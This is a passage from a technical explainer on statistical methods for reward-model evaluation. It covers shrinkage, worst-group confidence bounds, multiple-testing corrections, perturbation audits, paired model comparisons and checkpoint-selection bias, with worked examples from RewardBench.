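Regression can also test whether a combination of attributes has an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings. All five systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and the regression moved the estimates for both groups toward the mean. When the researchers treated the recordings as independent, the results suggested that race and gender had a combined effect of this kind. But the recordings came from only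 105 speakers. After the researchers averaged the results for each speaker, the separate effects were enough to explain the data.

### Can shrinkage hide a failing group?

The objection to all these shrinkage methods is that 65% might be the group's true accuracy. If the reward model really gets 35% of a small group's pairs wrong, reporting 78% makes a serious failure look like a slight weakness. Shrinkage also changes scores most for the groups with the least data.

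Clinical trials face the same problem when a drug seems not to work for some patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients. The new treatment had a hazard ratio of 0.66 overall, where values below 1 favour the treatment. Among low-risk patients, the observed ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. The shrunken estimates for this group ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the method and its settings, and all suggested a benefit, though the true ratio is unknown.

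Wolbers and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of a drug, so the true effects were known. The drug helped most patients but had no effect in one of 25 overlapping subgroups. They compared the ordinary estimates with six versions of shrinkage. Effects are on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no effect and −0.39 is the benefit in most other subgroups.

| | No shrinkage | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the subgroup where the drug fails | 0.00 | −0.24 to −0.09 |
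| That subgroup has the worst estimate | 51% of trials | 63% to 67% |
| Bias in whichever subgroup has the worst estimate | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.11 |

The first row supports the objection, because shrinkage overestimated the failing subgroup's accuracy. But shrinkage also identified that subgroup as the worst more often, because it stopped smaller, noisier subgroups from coming last by chance. It also removed most of the underestimate in the lowest reported accuracy, which is the figure people see in practice.

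The type of shrinkage also matters. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) reports that ridge regression identified the failing subgroup only 20% of the time, compared with 51% without shrinkage and 65% with a horseshoe prior, which pulls small differences strongly toward zero but leaves large ones mostly intact.

These simulations only partly answer the objection, because the failing subgroup contained 30% of the patients, and a small failing group is a harder case. The table uses the earlier example of five groups of 400 pairs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and one group of 50. It shows how often the small group comes last before and after empirical Bayes shrinkage, with $\mu = 0.80$, $\tau = 0.03$ and standard errors calculated at 80%.

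| True accuracy of the small group | Has the lowest observed score | Has the lowest shrunken score |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 34% | 15% |
| 65% | 97% | 83% |

Shrinkage more than halves the false alarms, but it misses the failing group in 17% of evaluations instead of 3%. A true accuracy of 65% is five standard deviations below the mean in the two-level model, so the model assigns such a failure almost no probability. An evaluator who thinks such failures happen should use a larger $\tau$ or a prior with heavier tails, such as the horseshoe.

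The low score alone doesn't show whether the group fits the two-level model. Even if the true accuracies of 23 groups of 46 pairs each followed the model, the chance of at least one group scoring 65% or lower would be about a quarter. Wolbers and colleagues recommend showing shrunken estimates next to the ordinary ones, and this would also work for reward models. A reader who sees both 65% and 78% for a group of 46 pairs can tell that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how the group relates to the others. Testing a hundred new pairs from the group would give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of less than five points, which is usually enough to tell the two figures apart.

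## Confidence bounds and tests for the worst group

A shrunken score is still a point estimate, and the true minimum may be well below it. Testing the minimum requires a correction for the number of groups if a critic wants to claim that the reward model fails in at least one group, but not if a developer wants to claim that it is accurate enough in every group.

### Certifying every group

Suppose a developer will release a reward model only if its true accuracy is above some floor in every group. For each group $g$, the developer computes an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound $L_g$, which exceeds the true accuracy $A_g$ in at most 5% of evaluations. The lowest of these bounds is a valid 95% lower bound for the lowest true group accuracy.

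To prove this, let $w$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. Nobody knows which group that is, but it doesn't depend on the test results. The lowest bound can't be higher than $L_w$, so it can exceed the true minimum only if $L_w$ exceeds $A_w$:

$$P\big(\min_g L_g > \min_g A_g\big) \;\le\; P(L_w > A_w) \;\le\; 0.05 .$$

The proof doesn't depend on the number of groups. The groups can overlap or share prompts, provided the evaluator fixed them beforehand and each bound is valid for its own group.

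Among the six subsets of Chat Hard, the reward model ArmoRM has its lowest confidence bound on GPTOut, where it got 31 of 47 pairs right. The exact method gives a bound of 53%, only slightly better than chance, so we can say with 95% confidence that ArmoRM's true accuracy is above 53% on all six subsets.

This argument supports a single lower bound for all the groups. Separate bounds for six subsets, such as "above 53% on GPTOut" and "above 61% on Neighbor", do need a correction, because each has its own 5% risk of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%.

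High accuracy is hard to certify for small groups. If a model gets all $n$ pairs right, its exact lower bound is the accuracy at which a perfect score would have a 5% probability, or $0.05^{1/n}$. The smallest subset of RewardBench has 28 pairs, which gives a bound of 0.898, so even a model that made no mistakes on the whole benchmark could be certified to have a worst-group accuracy of only about 90%. A lower bound of 95% requires 59 pairs without an error, and a lower bound of 99% requires 299.

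Adding groups makes true certificates harder to obtain, though it doesn't make false ones more likely. Suppose the floor is 75% and the true accuracy is 80% in every group. With about 440 independent pairs, a single group has an 80% chance of passing. Six such groups all pass in only 26% of evaluations, and 23 groups all pass in less than 1%. An 80% chance of certifying all 23 requires about 1,090 pairs in each, or about 25,000 in total.

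The bound is also lower than it needs to be when groups are tied. If six independent groups have the same true accuracy, the certificate is wrong only if all six bounds are too high at once, which happens with probability $0.05^6$, less than one in ten million.

### Claiming that some group falls short

A critic who looks through the results for a failing group has the opposite problem. Let $U_g$ be a one-sided 95% upper bound for each group, and suppose the critic announces a failure whenever any $U_g$ is below the floor. If the true accuracy of all $K$ groups is exactly at the floor, each group has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm. For independent groups, the chance of at least one is

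$$1 - 0.95^K ,$$

or 26% for six groups and 69% for 23. A certificate is false only if the results for one particular group are misleading, whereas misleading results for *any* group can produce a false accusation.

The Bonferroni correction tests each group at the level $\alpha/K$ instead of $\alpha$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false accusation is at most $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$, even if the groups are dependent. Holm's version is never less sensitive:

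1. For each group, calculate a p-value, the probability of getting that many pairs right or fewer if the true accuracy were exactly at the floor.
2. Compare the smallest p-value with $\alpha/K$, the next with $\alpha/(K-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the groups before it count as failing.

Suppose $K_0$ of the groups meet the floor. At most $K-K_0$ failing groups can come before the first of these in the order, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/K_0$. The procedure therefore wrongly flags a group as failing only if at least one of these $K_0$ groups has a p-value of $\alpha/K_0$ or less, which has probability at most $\alpha$.

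The table shows the results of Holm's method for ArmoRM with a floor of 80% and $\alpha = 0.05$. The model scored above the floor on the other two subsets.

| Subset | Correct | p-value | Threshold | Shown to be below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 91 of 134 | 0.0007 | 0.0083 | yes |
| GPTOut | 31 of 47 | 0.017 | 0.010 | no |
| Manual | 32 of 46 | 0.062 | not reached | no |
| GPTInst | 71 of 92 | 0.29 | not reached | no |

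GPTOut has the lowest observed accuracy, but the evidence from Neighbor is stronger because Neighbor has almost three times as many pairs. If the critic had named GPTOut before seeing any scores, the critic would have needed only one test at the 5% level, and GPTOut's p-value of 0.017 would have been significant.

### An interval for the true minimum

The two arguments can be combined into a 95% interval with 2.5% of the risk at each end. The lower end is the lowest of the ordinary 97.5% lower bounds. The upper end is the Bonferroni upper bound of the lowest-scoring group $\hat{g}$, calculated at the level $0.025/K$. Except in at most 5% of evaluations,

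$$\min_g L_g \;\le\; \min_g A_g \;\le\; A_{\hat{g}} \;\le\; U_{\hat{g}} ,$$

so the interval contains both the true minimum and the true accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. Suppose six groups each have a standard error of 4 points and the lowest score is 70%. The interval runs from 62.2% to 80.6%. An uncorrected interval would stop at 77.8%.

The usual Bonferroni interval is symmetric, so it would also extend the lower end, to 59.4%, even though the lowest score is already too low on average. In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticise such intervals because each is centred on a biased estimate and has to be wide enough to make up for the bias. They simulated 100 candidates with the same true mean and calculated the narrowest symmetric interval with the right coverage, which is possible only if the true means are known. Even that interval was wider on average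 than an asymmetric one based on the same selection.

### Why bootstrapping the minimum fails

If one group is clearly the worst, you can get a 95% interval for worst-group accuracy by resampling the test pairs many times, recording the lowest group accuracy each time and taking the middle 95% of the results. This method fails when groups are nearly tied.

If two groups each have a true accuracy of 80% and a standard error of 4 points, the observed minimum is 2.3 points too low on average. When both groups happen to score 80%, the bootstrap correctly estimates this bias. When they score 76% and 84%, which is not unusual, the lower group stays lower in most resamples, and the bootstrap estimates a bias of only 0.2 points. More data doesn't solve the problem, because four times as many pairs would halve both the standard error and the typical gap between the two scores, and the bootstrap result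 depends on their ratio.

The minimum has a kink where two accuracies are equal, and standard resampling methods are inconsistent there. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) credit this result to Andrews (2000), who also proposed remedies such as resampling fewer observations at a time or first testing whether the candidates are tied. In their simulations of experiments that compare treatments, the resampling methods were sensitive to their settings, and no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. Cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, did best when they were similar.

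### Intervals for the group that scored lowest

Most research on this problem concerns the best of several candidates. Its results apply to the worst group if accuracy is replaced by error rate, because the group with the lowest accuracy has the highest error rate and so takes the place of the best candidate. This reverses the ends of the interval, so results about the lower end for the best candidate apply to the upper end for the worst group's accuracy.

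Uncorrected confidence intervals are especially unreliable when an algorithm has searched for the group. Neufeld and colleagues fitted regression trees, which divide the data into regions with similar outcomes, to simulated data and calculated ordinary 90% intervals for the mean of a region found this way. Only 35.8% of the intervals contained the true mean when the outcomes were pure noise, compared with 88.7% when the signal was medium and 91.0% when it was strong. An evaluator who runs such a search on a reward model's errors can't tell in advance how strong the signal is.

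A corrected interval can have the right coverage overall but too little when the group with the lowest measured accuracy isn't truly the worst. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate was better than the others by four standard errors, and applied Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals to whichever candidate scored highest. Coverage was 98.3% overall, 100% when the truly best candidate scored highest, and 81.1% when another one did. They therefore argue for conditional coverage, which requires an interval to contain the true value 90% of the time among the evaluations that select any given candidate. For reward models, this matters most when a developer acts on which group came last, for example by buying more tax data because tax had the lowest accuracy.

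The basic conditional method, also called the polyhedral method, uses the distribution of the group's score given that it was below all the others. If the scores are normal and independent, this is a normal distribution cut off at the second-lowest score. When the lowest group is far below the rest, the cut-off has little effect and the interval is close to the ordinary one. Near a tie, a wide range of true accuracies could have produced the result, so the interval becomes extremely wide. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that its expected width is infinite.

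The hybrid method of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey limits this width. It first constructs simultaneous intervals for all groups, using part of the permitted error. It then conditions on the group having been selected and on its simultaneous interval containing the true value. If a tenth of a 5% error rate goes to a Bonferroni first step with six groups, the final interval extends at most about 3.3 standard errors in either direction. However, the method guarantees only overall coverage, and its interval stays slightly wider than the ordinary one even when the worst group is obvious. Berman and colleagues found it overly conservative in their simulations. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it as typically the most powerful choice when the scores are approximately normal with a known covariance.

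Their own method, the zoom correction, makes weaker assumptions. It needs only a limit on how likely errors of each size are in each group's score, and it allows any dependence between groups. It starts from a simultaneous interval and removes most of the correction for groups that are far from coming last. In the version for equal standard errors, let $S(r)$ be the probability that a group's score is off by more than $r$, and let $\hat\Delta_g$ be the distance of group $g$ above the lowest score. The upper margin $r$ solves

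$$\alpha = \sum_{g} S\!\left(\max\left\{r,\; \frac{\hat\Delta_g - r}{3}\right\}\right).$$

A group with a large $\hat\Delta_g$ adds almost nothing to the sum, so $r$ can be smaller. However, the margin is the same as Bonferroni's unless some $\hat\Delta_g$ exceeds four times the Bonferroni margin. With six groups and a standard error of 4 points, that threshold is 42 points, and few reward models show a difference that large. The correction becomes useful when the standard error is 1 point. In that case, if the lowest group is 15 points below the other five, the upper margin is 1.96 points instead of Bonferroni's 2.64.

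The zoom interval also covers the true minimum, and the set of groups within two upper margins of the lowest score contains the truly worst one with the same confidence. In the example with a standard error of 4 points, any group within 21 points of the lowest score could be the worst. Zrnic and Fithian also give a version for unequal standard errors.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, avoid the extreme widths of the polyhedral method by adding randomness to the selection. Translated to the worst group, their rule draws group $g$ with a probability proportional to

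$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\hat{A}_g}{\tau\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group scores and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. Low-scoring groups are the most likely to be drawn. Because the evaluator chose these probabilities, the distribution of the score given the selection has an exact formula for normal data, and the interval follows from it. The coverage is conditional on the selected group, and the theory extends to proportions in large samples.

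In their simulations, which selected the top three candidates, polyhedral intervals on binomial data were 70% longer than the randomised intervals when the candidates were close and 19% longer when they were well separated. The randomised intervals were also at most as long as those from the zoom correction.

The drawback is that the selected group may not be the one with the lowest score. Bakshi and colleagues ran simulations that selected sets of three candidates, and set $\tau$ to one over the logarithm of the number of possible sets. For selecting one group out of $K$, that rule would give $\tau = 1/\log K$. Applied to ArmoRM's six Chat Hard subsets, it selects GPTOut, the lowest-scoring subset, 42% of the time, Neighbor 30% and Manual 22%. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to investigate a weak group, since these three have similar scores, but awkward for a leaderboard, because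 two people could run the method on the same results and report different worst groups.

| Method | What the interval covers | Near a tie | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | all groups at once | same width as always | valid interval for each group |
| Conditional (polyhedral) | selected group, given its selection | extremely wide | normal scores, known covariance |
| Hybrid | selected group, overall | limited by the simultaneous interval | normal scores, known covariance |
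| Zoom | selected group and true minimum, overall | same as the simultaneous interval | limits on the errors, any dependence |
| Randomised | randomly selected group, given its selection | much narrower than polyhedral | normal scores or large samples |

The asymmetric interval described earlier is usually enough for a routine benchmark report because it requires only the number of correct pairs in each group.

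### Searching a large family of groups

An auditor may want to examine every combination of topic, language and response length. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents methods for computing lower or upper confidence bounds that hold for all such groups at once, even when there are infinitely many. The auditor can therefore look at the results before choosing which groups' bounds to report.

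In one of their examples, a model predicts ranges that are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They treated 1,275 intervals of the input variable as groups and tested the model on 4,000 simulated data points. With 95% confidence, the ranges contain the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% on every interval of length 2. The lowest of the ordinary bounds would be enough to make either statement alone, but making both, along with similar statements for every other length, requires simultaneous bounds.

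For preference accuracy, the basic procedure would be:

1. Resample the test pairs with replacement.
2. For each group, subtract its original accuracy from its accuracy in the resample.
3. Record the largest of these differences over all groups.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile as the margin to subtract from every group's score.

Resampling avoids the problem with ties here because step 2 removes the differences between the groups' scores and leaves only the noise. However, the score of a group of three pairs can easily change by 33 or 67 points between resamples, so the smallest groups determine the largest difference, and every other group gets their very wide margin. Small groups also make the percentile itself unreliable.

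Cherian and Candès first stabilise the calculation by multiplying each difference by the group's share of the original data and its share of the resample, which is roughly the square of its share. Reversing this at the end divides the margin by the squared share, which overcorrects. A group with 5% of the pairs gets a margin 100 times as large as one with 50%, although its standard error is only about three times as large. They therefore rescale the differences again so that the margin, like a standard error, is proportional to one over the square root of the share. Below a minimum share, such as 1%, they stop adjusting for size, so margins again grow quickly as groups get smaller. On RewardBench, 1% of the pairs is about 30, so the smallest subset would be just below this limit. Rescaling slightly loosens the bounds for the largest groups but makes the bounds for most others usable.

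Their method for flagging groups controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. This is a weaker guarantee than controlling the chance of any wrong flag. They applied the method to COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Cherian and Candès accept more errors in flagging because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. That is reasonable for a developer deciding where to collect more data. But a low average rate of false flags doesn't help someone whose only flag is wrong, so anyone publishing a single accusation against another company's reward model should use Holm's method.

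### Reward Auditor

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use hypothesis tests to check whether a reward model becomes less confident in the right answer when the wording or format of a preference pair changes but the better response stays the same. They call a model suitable for a type of change, or perturbation, if its confidence falls by no more than a tolerable amount.

Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response. For each pair $i$, let $M_i$ be this probability on the original version and $M'_i$ on the perturbed one, and let $D_i = M_i - M'_i$ be the drop. With $N$ pairs, the effect size $d$ and the test statistic $t$ are

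$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(D_i)}{\text{sd}(D_i)}, \qquad t = \sqrt{N}\,d .$$

The paired permutation test assumes that a perturbation with no systematic effect is as likely to raise confidence on a pair as to lower it by the same amount. The test randomly flips the signs of the $D_i$, recalculates $t$ and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the recalculated values are at least as large as the original $t$, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. Adding 1 to $c$ and $B$ prevents a p-value of zero, which a limited number of random flips can't justify.

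Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten perturbations, five of the prompt and five of the responses. The last column shows the number of models whose confidence dropped significantly on the chat pairs, as marked by asterisks in the paper's results table.

| Perturbation | Change | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | quotation marks or other formatting around instructions | 2 |
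| Punctuation | extra spaces around punctuation marks | 3 |
| Username | random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Web link | meaningless link after the prompt | 13 |
| Typing errors | characters replaced, swapped or deleted | 11 |
| Length | longer, more detailed responses | 4 |
| Structure | detailed responses in Markdown | 9 |
| Synonyms | key words replaced with synonyms | 20 |
| Translation | responses in another language | 22 |
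| Structured translation | translated, expanded and put in Markdown | 11 |

Of the 260 tests, 107 were significant, compared with 13 expected by chance if no perturbation had an effect and every test used the 5% level. Most of the significant drops are therefore probably real. The largest effect size was 0.906, for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct on Markdown responses. According to the paper's text, 21 of the 26 models fail on both prompt and response perturbations, but going by the asterisks, only 15 fail on both and 22 fail on at least one. The models were much more stable on maths and code than on chat and safety.

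To allow for the number of tests, the paper adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. For $L$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ p-values are below $\alpha k/L$, and counts those as discoveries. Zang and colleagues divide each threshold by an estimate of the probability that there is no real effect. If response perturbations seem to cause more real drops than prompt perturbations, the tests for response perturbations get higher thresholds. This may explain why an effect of 0.109 has an asterisk in the table while one of 0.192 for another model doesn't.

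The theoretical guarantee for this version is weak. The paper's theorem limits the false discovery rate to $\alpha$ plus several extra terms, and with ten tests and $\alpha = 5\%$, one of those terms alone raises the limit to at least 39%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The rule for declaring a model unsuitable requires a significant p-value and an observed effect size above the tolerable margin. But a significant p-value is evidence only that some effect exists, so the true effect could still be smaller than the margin.

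The paper's case for the permutation test over the ordinary paired t-test is also less convincing than it looks. On skewed data, the permutation test's p-values closely tracked those from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with rank correlations above 0.85 for every perturbation. The t-test's p-values did not track Wilcoxon's closely, and for structured translation the correlation was −0.02. But the permutation test uses the same $t$ statistic as the t-test, and with more than a hundred pairs the two should give nearly the same p-values. The discrepancy may come from comparing one-sided tests with a two-sided one.

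A significant result from Reward Auditor doesn't mean that a model's accuracy on the perturbed pairs is low. If confidence falls from 95% to 75% on every pair, the model still ranks every pair correctly. Conversely, a model with 48% accuracy on law questions both before and after a perturbation can pass the audit. The effect size doesn't measure lost accuracy either, because a one-point drop that is very consistent across pairs can have a larger $d$ than a twenty-point drop that varies a lot.

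Confidence also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change its rankings, but a reward difference of 0.3 becomes 3, and the confidence rises from 57% to 95%. Two models that rank every original and perturbed pair identically can therefore get different effect sizes.

Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from accuracy. Across the 26 models, its rank correlation with the change in accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.67, depending on the domain and the perturbation. They argue that confidence is the more useful signal for training. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train one language model on ordinary data and another on perturbed data. GPT-4o then judged how often the model trained on perturbed data gave the better answer. The rank correlation between the reward model's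 risk and this win rate was −0.88, compared with a non-significant −0.26 for the change in accuracy. However, choosing reward models from the two extremes of the risk score tends to strengthen its correlation with anything related to it, and the accuracy measure had no such advantage. The comparison also used only ten reward models, so it is suggestive at best.

An evaluator could still use the perturbed pairs to measure worst-group accuracy by treating each of the ten perturbations as a group. They would count the pairs the reward model ranks correctly in each group, use the counts to calculate a lower confidence bound on each group's accuracy, and take the lowest of the ten bounds. All ten groups would contain versions of the same original pairs, but neither that bound nor Holm's method requires the groups to be independent.

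## Comparing reward models by their worst groups

A confidence bound describes one reward model, but developers usually have to choose between several. Papers on new training methods also usually claim an improvement over an older method. Before testing such a claim, we need to know which groups we are comparing.

### Three comparisons that can disagree

Let $A_g$ be the accuracy of an old model on group $g$ and $B_g$ the accuracy of a new one. "Better on the worst group" can refer to any of three differences:

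- the difference on one group fixed in advance, $B_g - A_g$;
- the difference between the minima, $\min_g B_g - \min_g A_g$, where the two models may have different worst groups;
- the largest gain in any group, $\max_g (B_g - A_g)$.

In this invented example, each group has 400 pairs.

| Group | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 72% | 70% | −2 |
| Medicine | 64% | 68% | +4 |
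| Coding | 80% | 66% | −14 |
| Safety | 78% | 90% | +12 |
| Minimum | 64% | 66% | +2 |

Both models average 73.5% across the groups. A developer who had decided in advance to compare them on law would keep the old model. A leaderboard that ranks models by their lowest group accuracy would put the new model 2 points ahead, and someone promoting the new model could cite its 12-point gain on safety.

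The 2-point rise in the minimum isn't a change in any group, because it compares medicine under the old model with coding under the new one. If $w$ is the old model's worst group and $v$ the new model's, then

$$B_v - A_v \;\le\; \min_g B_g - \min_g A_g \;\le\; B_w - A_w .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the new model's minimum is at most $B_w$, and the left-hand one holds because the old model's minimum is at most $A_v$. A new model that is no more accurate on the old model's worst group therefore cannot have a higher minimum.

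Sampling error doesn't bias the difference on a fixed group, but it makes the largest gain too high on average, for the same reason that it makes the lowest score too low. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy in each of six groups of 100 pairs, and that one is right and the other wrong on 20 pairs in each group. The largest observed gain then averages 5.7 points, and with 23 such groups it averages 8.6.

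The difference between two models' observed minimum accuracies can be biased in either direction, because the two minima may be too low by different amounts. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 80% in all six groups, and another has 75.5% in one group and 90% in the other five. The first model's true minimum is 4.5 points higher, but its observed minimum averages 74.9%, compared with 75.5% for the second model.

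To compare the minima cautiously, we can subtract an upper bound for the old model's true minimum from a lower bound for the new model's, allowing each bound a 2.5% risk of error. In the invented example, the lowest of the new model's ordinary lower bounds is 61.4%, and the old model's upper bound, corrected for four groups, is 70.0%. At 95% confidence, the new model's true minimum could still be as much as 8.6 points lower than the old model's.

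### Paired comparison

Two models tested on the same pairs tend to find the same pairs difficult, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation. For each pair, subtract one model's result (1 or 0) from the other's. If only the first model is right on $b$ of the $n$ pairs and only the second is right on $c$, the mean difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

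Pairs on which both models are right or both are wrong contribute only to $n$. Miller also gives a version that uses each model's own standard error and the correlation $r$ between their scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B .$$

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, which looks like an arithmetic slip.)

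McNemar's test uses only the discordant counts, $b$ and $c$. If the models have the same true accuracy, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either model, like a fair coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at least $\max(b,c)$ heads in $b+c$ tosses, capped at 1. Chandrahas's software, evalci, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a chi-squared approximation otherwise.

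On RewardBench 2, all 21 models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on precise instruction following, so comparing their worst-domain scores means comparing their scores on that domain. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on it, at 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second, at 61.9%. The domain has 160 prompts, so the two models got 106 and 99 right. Whether the seven-prompt lead is statistically significant depends on how often the two models disagreed.

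| Only Skywork right | Only Gemini right | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.8 points | 0.8 to 8.0 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 8 | 3.0 points | −1.5 to 10.2 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 23 | 4.5 points | −4.5 to 13.3 | 0.41 |

The lead is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most nine prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong. So few would be surprising for a trained reward model and a prompted chat model. If their errors were unrelated, the expected number would be about 74. A Stanford database has item-level results for 188 systems on the benchmark of Malik and colleagues, so anyone can count these prompts if both models are among the 188.

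Gemini's score also had a small advantage because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each generative model and reported whichever did better. One prompt asks the model to pick the best of the four responses, and the other asks it to rate each response separately.

A larger test could settle the question. If the true difference is 4.4 points, we would need about 580 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it at the disagreement rate in the table's second row, and about 1,350 at the rate in the third. If each model were tested on separate prompts, we would need nearly 1,900 per model.

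McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, so it doesn't suit RM-Bench, which repeats comparisons on each prompt. One solution is to average each model's results for each prompt and compare the averages. Miller also gives a clustered version of the paired standard error.

### Training runs and batch sizes

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another on a certain kind of pair, but not that it was trained by a better method, because retraining the same model with a different random seed gives different scores.

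In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B five times in the standard way. Its mean accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section was 66.8%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. For five runs, that implies a standard deviation of 4.0 points between runs, about three times the error from the limited number of test pairs. On Chat Hard, the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.9 points, less than half the error from the test pairs. An evaluator therefore can't use the variation in one group to predict the variation in another.

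With $R$ runs of each method and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ between runs, the variance of the difference between methods is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{R} + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}$ is the paired standard error of the scores averaged over runs. More runs reduce the first term, and more test pairs reduce the second. With one run per method and the variation that Mandal and colleagues found on Reasoning, two equally good methods could easily differ by 10 points.

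Even one finished model can get different scores on the same pairs. A user of RewardBench's software tested the model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost on a preference dataset and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. The batch size is the number of texts the software processes together, and it shouldn't affect the result. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post by the benchmark's developers, reports several causes:

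- Small numerical differences arise in most modern language models, partly from how they encode word positions. Higher-precision arithmetic reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.
- When the software shortened long texts, it sometimes cut off the final token, where it reads the reward.
- Many published reward models have the wrong number of outputs in their configuration.
- Some users format conversations with the wrong template for the model.
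- The DeBERTa family of models had faulty batch processing. Five copies of one text in a single batch received scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

The developers stopped shortening texts and moved the padding (filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long). In reruns on 985 prompts after these changes, accuracy varied by 0.9 to 1.4 points with batch size. One stronger model got 753 pairs right with a batch size of 1 and 764 with a batch size of 20.

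Interconnects concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most results. The reruns suggest the lower end of that range once the software is set up properly. They don't support the post's plausible proposal that models with similar scores for chosen and rejected responses are more sensitive to such noise. With the correct template, the beaver model had almost no gap between its mean scores and varied by 0.9 points, while the stronger model had a large gap and varied by 1.1.

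On 160 prompts, one percentage point of accuracy is one or two prompts, so batch size alone probably wouldn't erase a seven-prompt lead, but it could easily change which of two nearly tied groups comes last. Evaluators should score every model with the same batch size and numerical precision, using each model's own template. Scoring one model twice with different batch sizes shows how many pairs change order.

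### Choosing a checkpoint by its worst group

Developers often save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. This favors checkpoints that scored well by chance, which biases the selected score upward and works against the downward bias from taking the minimum across groups.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% on each of six groups of 100 pairs, and their results are independent. One checkpoint's lowest observed group accuracy averages about 75%, but the highest of the 20 minima averages about 79%. A developer who compares the best of 20 new checkpoints with a single run of an old method will therefore see an average gain of about four points even if the methods are equally good.

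The result of 79% is close to the true minimum of 80% because the two biases nearly cancel here, but they don't in general cancel. With two groups instead of six, the best of 20 observed minima would average about 84%, well above the true minimum.

Real checkpoints are usually tested on the same pairs and make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance. If any two checkpoints disagree on about eight of every 100 pairs, the best observed minimum averages about 78%, and the selection adds three points instead of four. Some luck remains even with shared pairs, because an unusually easy sample of law questions raises every checkpoint's law score.

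The solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of pairs and report its result on a separate set. On these fresh pairs, the chosen checkpoint's observed minimum would average 75% again. That is still below the true 80%, but it is now comparable with one run of an old method, and the confidence bounds from the previous section apply. Without a second set, one can divide the permitted error rate of each lower bound by the number of checkpoints. For 20 checkpoints and a standard error of 4 points, the 95% bound is then 11.2 points below the score instead of 6.6.

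The same applies to settings of the training method and to any other choice based on the scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a method that blends scores from a small and a large language model. It reached 83.2% on the RewardBench 2 data used to tune it but 80.2% on held-out data, below the 81.5% from averaging eight of the large model's scores per response. Without the held-out set, the blend would have looked like an improvement, although that set had only about 340 prompts, so some of the drop may be chance.

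### Comparing many models

A leaderboard of $M$ models implies $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or 210 for the 21 models on RewardBench 2. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends first testing whether the models differ at all. His model for the score of model $m$ on question $i$ is

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m} ,$$

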